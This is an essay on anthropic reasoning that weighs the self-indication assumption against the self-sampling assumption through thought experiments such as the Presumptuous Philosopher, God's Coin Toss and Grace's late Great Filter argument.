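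Carlsmith also looked for a case in which SIA does misjudge the future, and nearly found one. A boulder is rolling towards a puppy and will almost certainly crush it. You set up a machine that will make a trillion copies of you, with all your memories, in sealed white rooms, but only if the boulder swerves. Before you go into a white room yourself, the chance of a swerve under SIA is the ordinary one, say one in a million. Once you are inside, you might be any of the copies, so under SIA the odds are about a million to one in favour of the boulder having swerved. But when you walk out, you will almost certainly find the puppy dead.

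Bentham's Bulldog objects that people who refuse to update on being first can expect their credence to rise, but a believer in SIA could also have predicted this change of mind. Carlsmith replies that the person in the room is someone at a particular moment who might not have existed, and who was much likelier to exist if the boulder swerved, rather than simply you a minute later. He concedes that SIA's verdicts here "aren't entirely innocuous". But a believer in SIA has no reason to seek out such a machine, whereas a believer in SSA could hope to save the puppy by resolving to create a trillion strangers if it dies, much as Lazy Adam hoped for his deer.

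The same paper compares existing to finding a blueberry, which gives you some reason to think the world has more blueberries. An obvious objection is that finding one in a small area is evidence that blueberries are common there, but not that the universe is big. Bentham's Bulldog replies with a different example, in which you first think of one particular possible blueberry and then learn that it exists, by a method that would have found it anywhere. That favours a universe with more blueberries, and he thinks your own existence is like this, because you would know that you existed wherever you were.

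The revised comparison gives the answer he wants only because you chose the blueberry before you checked, and you can't choose yourself before finding out whether you exist.

### The eggs

His next thought experiment, the Presumptuous Hatcher, supplies the missing moment of choice. There are a googolplex of eggs, which is 10^(10^100). On one hypothesis they all hatch and become people. On the other, only a few million do. You have hatched, and you conclude that the first hypothesis is far likelier. He then imagines that everyone spent a few seconds awake in the egg, thinking about their chances of hatching, and argues as follows:

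1. If everyone thought about it in the egg, the hatcher's reasoning is correct.
2. If the reasoning is correct in that case, it is also correct when nobody thought about it in the egg.
3. If it is correct when nobody thought about it in the egg, the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning is correct.
4. So the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning is correct.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. You are awake in the egg, knowing that hatching is almost impossible on one hypothesis and certain on the other, and then you hatch. Believers in SSA can accept the premise, because everyone in an egg is an observer whichever hypothesis is true.

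People who accept SSA will deny premise 2. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a few seconds of thought before birth can't affect how you should reason about your existence now. But those seconds also add almost a googolplex of observers to the second hypothesis, people who were awake for a moment and never hatched. Without those seconds, the eggs that fail to hatch contain nobody, and on SSA only people who exist count. The premise is intuitive, since it seems odd that a moment of consciousness in other people's eggs should matter so much, but someone who already accepts SSA is committed to saying that it does.

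Premise 3 has a different problem. Both egg hypotheses start with the same eggs, so there is a fixed pool of possible people, and the hypotheses differ only about how many of them come to exist. T1 and T2 don't come with such a pool. If we give T1 10^24 eggs and T2 10^36, and all of them hatch on both theories, then hatching is certain either way and favours neither theory. To get the philosopher's verdict, we have to assume that both theories share the same possible people, most of whom never exist if T1 is true, and anyone who doubts SIA can doubt that assumption.

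A commenter on *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* similarly objected that SIA assumes people are a random sample from a finite set of immaterial souls. Bentham's Bulldog denies that SIA needs a bank of souls, and he doesn't mention one when he states it in terms of centers. But the egg example doesn't support that version of SIA, because the hatcher's reasoning was compelling only when your egg existed before anyone knew whether it would hatch.

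### The archaeologist

He also argues that SSA implies a similarly presumptuous verdict. In the Presumptuous Archaeologist, researchers uncover strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans similar enough to us to belong in our reference class. A philosopher who accepts SSA tells them their data must be wrong, because if so many people had come before us, we would be very unlikely to find ourselves so late in human history.

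Strong enough archaeological evidence would overrule this philosopher. Suppose that on one hypothesis there were one quadrillion prehistoric people and about 110 billion later ones, and on the rival hypothesis there were almost no prehistoric people. On the first hypothesis, a random member of the whole group has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being one of the later people, so SSA favours the rival by a factor of about 9,000. Archaeological evidence that favours the first hypothesis by a larger factor would outweigh this. A quadrillion people is about seven for every square metre of land on Earth, so if they had existed, archaeologists would almost certainly find enough evidence. The LessWrong post's earlier version has quintillions of Neanderthals, but even one quintillion raises the factor only to about nine million.

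SSA doesn't require anyone to reject overwhelming archaeological evidence, contrary to what Bentham's Bulldog claims. Its odds against a large prehistoric population would reach the Presumptuous Philosopher's trillion to one only if that population were about 10^23 people. The inference is also about the past, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that your situation can be evidence for surprising past events.

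Carlsmith's version with Earth at the centre is a better match. SIA favours neither theory in that case, but if everyone belongs to your reference class, SSA favours the smaller universe by the full factor of a trillion, because people on Earth make up a much larger share of the smaller universe's population. A philosopher who follows SSA can therefore lose money to the physicists too. Katja Grace had argued in *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* that the two sides are equally presumptuous, and that people should move towards SIA because they usually count presumptuousness only against SIA.

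Another commenter on the LessWrong post called this kind of defence "whataboutism", since SSA's mistakes don't excuse SIA's. That objection is fair if we are asking whether SIA is true, because both principles might be false, but less fair if we are choosing between them. Carlsmith calls the philosopher's confidence a very bad result, but he finds SSA about as presumptuous on cosmology and worse on unflipped coins, and concludes that we should consider accepting the verdict.

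### Being unsure of SIA

Bentham's Bulldog has one more way to make the verdict easier to accept, which he again credits to Carlsmith. Philosophers disagree so much about SIA that nobody should be completely sure of it, so nobody should actually give T2 odds of a trillion to one. If you have 90% credence in SIA and 10% in SSA, which treats T1 and T2 as equally likely, your credence in T2 before the experiment is about 95%.

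Now suppose the experiment favours the smaller universe, T1, by a million to one. Carlsmith describes a simple way of combining SIA and SSA, which he calls naive. You work out what you should believe after the result under each principle, then average the answers using the same weights, 90% for SIA and 10% for SSA. SIA still favours T2 by a million to one, and SSA now favours T1 by a million to one, so you end up about 10% confident of T1. This is less extreme than the original philosopher's verdict, but you are still about 90% confident of T2 despite strong experimental evidence against it.

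The alternative is to treat SIA as one more hypothesis that the experiment can test:

| Possibility | Before the experiment | After it favours T1 |
|---|---|---|
| SIA is right and T2 is true | 90% | about 0.002% |
| SIA is right and T1 is true | almost zero | almost zero |
| SSA is right and T2 is true | 5% | about 0.0001% |
| SSA is right and T1 is true | 5% | about 99.998% |

This time the smaller universe comes out far more probable, as the physicists would expect. But your credence in SIA falls from 90% to about 1 in 56,000, because the result was so improbable under SIA. If the experiment had favoured T2, your credence in SIA would have risen only to about 95%. It is odd for a physics experiment to refute a rule about how to weigh evidence, though Carlsmith thinks a result this surprising might reasonably make the philosopher doubt SIA. Appealing to uncertainty can therefore lead you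 to follow the experiment, but only if you also treat the experiment as strong evidence against SIA.

A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's Substack thought the appeal to uncertainty was an excuse. The commenter wrote that it's fine to admit you could be wrong, but that Bentham's Bulldog calls SIA obviously true, follows it wherever it leads, and remembers his uncertainty only when SIA makes a crazy prediction. Bentham's Bulldog replied that if you aren't sure of your favourite theory, in ethics or anywhere else, you should never take its implications at face value.

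That is sensible general advice, but it helps his opponents just as much. In the coin case, if someone with 90% credence in SSA and 10% in SIA learns that she is first and averages the two answers, her credence in heads is about 95% instead of 99.9%. Someone with 90% credence in SIA has the same 95% credence in T2 before the experiment.

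## Whether existing is evidence, and what follows if it is

Supporters of SIA and supporters of SSA mostly accept the same rules of probability, but they disagree about whether you may treat your own existence as something that could have failed to happen. SIA supporters think you may, so they count it as evidence, while SSA supporters take it as a starting point that isn't evidence for anything.

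### Olum's two protocols

Olum illustrates the disagreement with a case called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Olum then replaces God with an experimenter who has a large pool of subjects, each in a separate waiting room, and describes two ways she could fill the numbered rooms.

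- Random: she picks ten people from the pool at random on heads, and a thousand on tails.
- Guaranteed: she includes you whichever way the coin lands, along with nine others on heads or 999 on tails, and assigns the rooms at random.

| Your credence in heads | On entering a numbered room | On learning that your number is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1% | 50% |
| Guaranteed | 50% | about 99% |

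Both sides can accept these numbers. Under the random protocol, you were a hundred times more likely to get a room if the coin landed tails, but your low room number cancels out that evidence for tails. Under the guaranteed protocol, getting a room isn't evidence either way, so your low number makes heads more likely, just as an early birth rank makes a short future more likely in the doomsday argument.

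Olum argues from symmetry that God's Coin Toss is like the random protocol, in which everyone in a numbered room can reason in the same way. The experimenter can guarantee places to at most ten people, because on heads she uses only ten, so on tails at least 990 people are there without a guarantee. God's Coin Toss gives nobody such a guarantee. A subject under the random protocol could say that she must have been among those chosen, since she is there, but that wouldn't change her odds. The same applies if you say that you must have been among those created, since you exist. To get the doomsday result, you have to think that God was bound to create you however the coin landed, and that on tails he also created many people he wasn't bound to create.

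This is a good argument against the guarantee, but it doesn't show that God's Coin Toss involves a pool. The subjects whom the experimenter passes over are still in their waiting rooms, whereas nobody is passed over in God's Coin Toss. Because the experiment's whole pool exists however the coin lands, a believer in SSA can accept every number in the table and still say that God's Coin Toss is like neither protocol. The same reply applies to the eggs of the Presumptuous Hatcher.

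In Olum's second argument, a coin toss creates 10 billion people if it lands tails and N people if it lands heads. If N is zero, you know that the coin landed tails. On SIA, your credence in heads is N ÷ (N + 10 billion), which shrinks steadily as N falls. On SSA, it stays at one half until N = 1, then drops to zero at N = 0. An SSA believer can answer that when N is at least 1, someone exists to wonder about the coin either way, but when N is zero, someone exists only if it lands tails. This answer is consistent, but it shows that on SSA you can already update on the fact that *someone* exists, just not on the fact that *you* do.

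### Souls and causes

For actual people, the pool would seem to be possible people waiting for a chance to be born, which is why the commenter on *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* accused SIA of relying on immaterial souls.

Another comment on the post proposes dropping both assumptions. Under this proposal, you would investigate the process that produced you, and reason as if you were a random sample from possible people, or from actual people, only if the process really took such a sample. This gives the right answer for both of Olum's protocols. It also blocks the first step of the doomsday argument, because no random draw assigned people their birth ranks.

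But in God's Coin Toss you know the whole process, and you still have to decide how likely each result of the coin toss is. God made some people and didn't pick one of them to be you. Similarly, someone who doesn't know her birth rank needs a credence about it even though no lottery took place.

The SIA update doesn't depend on how large the pool of possible people is. A commenter on *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* imagines a million vacant houses and a God who tosses a coin. On heads, God puts a licence plate in one house, and on tails, he puts a different plate in each. You learn that your own car's plate is in one of the houses. If there are M possible plates, the chance of this is 1/M on heads and 1,000,000/M on tails, so M cancels and the odds are a million to one for tails. But your car had its plate before the coin toss, whereas nobody has an identity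 before they exist, unless there are souls.

### Centers instead of souls

Bentham's Bulldog tries to do without a pool. His principle is that the relative odds of your being one center or another don't depend on which other centers exist. Suppose a fair coin toss creates person 1 on heads, and persons 2 and 3 on tails. You exist but don't know which person you are.

1. Compare person 1 with person 2, ignoring person 3. The coin would then create one person either way, so you are equally likely to be either.
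2. Compare person 1 with person 3, ignoring person 2. Again you are equally likely to be either.
3. So all three have the same probability, one third, and since two of them exist only on tails, heads has a probability of one third.

| You are | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (heads) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Person 2 (tails) | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Person 3 (tails) | 1/3 | 1/4 |

SSA breaks the principle because it makes you twice as likely to be person 1 as person 2, although the two would be equally likely if person 3 were never going to exist. Bentham's Bulldog asks why the odds that he is Bob rather than James should depend on whether Fred exists.

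With finite populations, the principle is equivalent to SIA. If other centers make no difference, each candidate gets a share of probability proportional to the ordinary probability of their world. Adding up the shares in each world gives SIA's formula, and the derivation also works in reverse. The principle can therefore support SIA only by being easier to believe.

The question about Bob makes SIA look easier to believe than it is. If Bob and James live in the same world, Fred is irrelevant under SSA too, because SSA gives Bob and James equal shares however many other people there are. The dispute arises only when Bob exists on heads and James on tails. A believer in SSA can then offer a principle that sounds as innocent as the claim that Fred is irrelevant: the odds of heads and tails don't depend on how many people each would create, provided each creates someone. The two principles conflict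 when heads and tails would create different numbers of people.

An argument from chance can break the tie in some cases. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, define Center Indifference as the rule that any two centers in the same world start out equally probable. This rule doesn't compare centers in different worlds, so Elga's argument for one third in Sleeping Beauty adds the premise that a fair coin due to land later has an even chance of heads, given that it is Monday. Persons 1, 2 and 3 exist only after the coin has landed, so this premise can't help there, and the argument has to rest on the centers principle alone. Dogramaci and colleagues also note that combining the two premises gives heads and tails unequal probabilities before you have any evidence, which they call strange for a fair coin.

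Ignoring other centers does have a practical advantage. Olum imagines a coin toss in which heads creates ten humans and tails creates ten humans and 990 chimpanzees, with the humans always in the first ten rooms. You know you are human. Under SIA, the probability of heads is 50%. Under SSA, it is 50% if chimpanzees are outside your reference class and about 99% if they are inside it. SSA therefore requires a theory about the minds of chimpanzees even though you already know your own species.

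One commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post rejects the whole method because, in probability theory, each run of an experiment has exactly one outcome. When the coin lands tails, Sleeping Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, so the commenter argues that the two awakenings can't be separate outcomes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that her *present* awakening can't be both. That seems correct, and an example in his post strongly supports it. If someone makes seven copies of you and is going to torture six of them in an hour, each copy should put its own chance of torture at 6/7, even though a single run contains all seven. The objection would also defeat the doomsday argument, which assigns a probability to being the 60-billionth human. But the reply doesn't address the commenter's other complaint, about how to divide probability between centers in different worlds.

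### The contraception cases

Elsewhere on Substack, Bentham's Bulldog starts from a case that nobody disputes and tries to reach SIA's conclusion in small steps. In each case, you wake alone in a white room and read a message about a fair coin.

In the first case, your parents were the only people in existence. If a coin landed heads, they used contraception that fails one time in a million, and if it landed tails, they used none and were certain to have a child. Your existence favours tails by a million to one. In the second, a generation of a million people all used the contraception on heads and none on tails. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the odds should stay the same, because the chance that your mother conceived doesn't depend on what other people were using. In the third, one couple had sex a million times under the same rules, and it seems irrelevant that one couple replaced the million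 people. In the last, which comes from Carlsmith, God creates one person on heads and a million on tails, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that how the people are made is irrelevant too.

SSA must reject the argument at some step, and which step depends on whether your reference class includes the parents. The table gives the odds in favour of tails, assuming a million acts in the second case.

| Case | SIA | SSA, parents excluded | SSA, parents included |
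|---|---|---|---|
| One couple, one act | 1,000,000 : 1 | 1,000,000 : 1 | 1,000,000 : 1 |
| A million people | 1,000,000 : 1 | about 1.6 : 1 | about 500,000 : 1 |
| One couple, a million acts | 1,000,000 : 1 | about 1.6 : 1 | about 3.8 : 1 |
| God's coin | 1,000,000 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

If you exclude the parents, the odds in favor of tails fall sharply once other people take part. With a million attempts, there is a 63% chance of at least one child even on heads, so it is not very surprising that somebody is in a white room. If you include the parents, the odds stay high at that step, because children would make up half of all people on tails and only about a millionth on heads. The odds fall at the next step, when the number of parents drops from a million to two.

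Neither place is comfortable, but excluding the parents is easier to defend. If you had picked out a particular woman beforehand, learning that she had conceived would favour tails by a million to one, however many others were trying. But you pick out your mother only as the woman who had you, and any woman who fits that description must have conceived. Bentham's Bulldog treats her as if you had chosen her in advance, and SSA rejects the same assumption when it is made about you.

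### Coins in other galaxies

His other supporting argument doesn't rely on that assumption. Take God's coin again, which creates one person if it lands heads and a million if it lands tails. If the coin is tossed only once, SSA gives even odds. Now suppose there has been a toss every million years since the universe began, about 13,800 in all. Nearly everyone ever created this way came from a toss that landed tails, so SSA agrees with SIA and favours tails for your own coin by about a million to one, even if you know it landed five minutes ago. Under SSA, then, your credence about your own coin depends on whether other coins were tossed long ago or in distant galaxies.

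Olum had made the same objection in 2000, finding it very strange that humanity's prospects should depend on whether there are aliens in regions that can never affect us. He also considered a case where a quantum event settles God's coin. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen and both groups of people exist, so even defenders of the doomsday argument agree that it doesn't apply. The risk of a disaster would then depend on how you interpret quantum mechanics.

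Leslie accepted the dependence on repetition, but denied that the best bet over many runs always reflects the probability in a single run. An SSA believer could instead exclude the people from other tosses from her reference class and stay at even odds. She would then accept even bets on heads that nearly everyone in her position loses.

### Infinitely many candidates

Under SIA, the more people a hypothesis says exist, the more your existence supports it, without limit. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a hundred-sided die that creates one person on a roll of 1 to 99 and infinitely many on a roll of 100. If a roll of 100 created only a million people, the chance of a lower roll under SIA would be about 0.01%. With infinitely many people, it falls to zero, setting aside any doubt about SIA itself.

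Equal probabilities for an endless list of people can't add up to one. *The Extremely Simple Explanation* replies that everyone has this problem in an infinite universe, and that you could give each person a probability of zero or an infinitely small one. Using zero undermines the derivation, which needs "I am the only person" to be 99 times likelier than "I am the first of infinitely many". If both probabilities are zero, their ratio is undefined. Infinitely small probabilities preserve the ratio but depart from standard probability theory.

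He then uses SIA to argue for God. Some infinities are larger than others, and even an infinite universe of stars and planets would hold only the smallest infinity of people. He thinks there are far more possible people than that, perhaps too many to form a set. SIA favours theories on which as many people as possible exist. He argues that a good and unlimited God would create them, whereas atheism offers no plausible explanation of how so many could exist.

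*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* also lists David Lewis's view that every possible world exists, and Max Tegmark's view that every mathematical structure does. On Substack, Bentham's Bulldog rejects both because they include endless worlds whose laws are about to break down, which would leave us no reason to trust that the sun will rise. When a commenter suggested a godless universe with enough copies, he conceded it was one of the better alternatives. He estimated that, if SIA extends to the largest infinities, the argument multiplies the odds of God's existence by a factor of 30 to 1,000.

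Another commenter, who had studied pure mathematics, replied that when no infinity is big enough, scientists say that the method has diverged and don't treat the result as information about the universe. The problem arises even if every possible population is finite. Suppose the population could be 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on before applying SIA. SIA multiplies each probability by the population, so every hypothesis gets a weight of 1. The weights add up to infinity, so they can't be converted into probabilities. Bentham's Bulldog can end the series of ever-larger infinities at a collection too large to be a set, but standard probability theory doesn't cover such collections.

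An endless future doesn't by itself undermine the reply to the doomsday argument, because the people who come after you aren't candidates for being you, so the odds stay at 1 to 19. But if the universe contains infinitely many Earths like ours, each hypothesis contains infinitely many people who might be you, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. Pairing the candidates one to one gives 1 to 19, but you can just as well pair two short-future candidates with every long-future one, which gives 2 to 19.

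Counting candidates per volume of space restores the first answer, as long as the two hypotheses differ only in what happens after the 60-billionth birth. Counting this way is an extra rule that the centers principle doesn't provide. Dogramaci and colleagues set infinite populations aside as an unsolved problem. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* on balance prefers SIA to a version of SSA, but concludes that the existing formal versions of both "fail spectacularly" in infinite worlds. A believer in SIA can't dismiss such worlds as far-fetched, because SIA makes her almost certain that she lives in one.

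### Grace's late filter

SIA can also bring back a form of doom, as Grace showed in *SIA doomsday* (2010). She argued that the Great Filter, the obstacle that keeps civilizations from spreading through space, probably lies ahead of us. Suppose there are a billion planets. If the filter is early, only one planet reaches our stage, and its civilization goes on to spread. If the filter is late, a million planets reach our stage, but only one of their civilizations spreads. Both hypotheses predict a single spreading civilization, so they explain the empty sky equally well. But the late filter puts a million times as many people in our position, so SIA favours it by a million to one. If the filter is late, a civilization like ours has only a one-in-a-million chance of spreading.

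Birth rank doesn't cancel this factor, because the extra people live at our stage and may have ranks similar to ours. *Very Bad News*, an Overcoming Bias blog post, reported the result with dismay, though its author had used self-indication approvingly in 2008.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't count this against SIA, because nothing like Lazy Adam's deer follows from it. He has a point, because if you knew a civilization's chance of surviving, SIA would leave your credence in its survival equal to that chance. Grace's argument is about what the chance is. Bentham's Bulldog also gives three reasons to doubt that we are doomed.

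The reply that an infinite universe contains equally many people like us wherever the filter falls implies that your credence about your own galaxy can depend on distant ones. Suppose God tosses one coin for an infinite universe, creating one person per galaxy on heads and a million per galaxy on tails. Both outcomes produce the same infinity of people, so by this reasoning the odds are even. But if he tosses a separate coin for each galaxy, the odds that yours landed tails are a million to one. The only difference is whether distant galaxies share your galaxy's coin, and Bentham's Bulldog finds this kind of dependence absurd in SSA. Counting people per volume of space avoids it, but then a late filter again means a million times as many people at our stage, which restores Grace's conclusion.

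If surviving civilizations ran vast simulations of early life, the simulated people would also count as people we might be, and with enough of them SIA would favour a universe with many survivors. We would still have to explain why we see no other civilizations, and we would probably be in a simulation ourselves.

His third reply is that SIA supports the existence of every possible person, and if they all exist, it doesn't predict how many live in our part of reality. SIA would then give no reason to expect a late filter. But it would also give no reason to prefer the larger of two universes, and he defends that preference in the case of the Presumptuous Philosopher.
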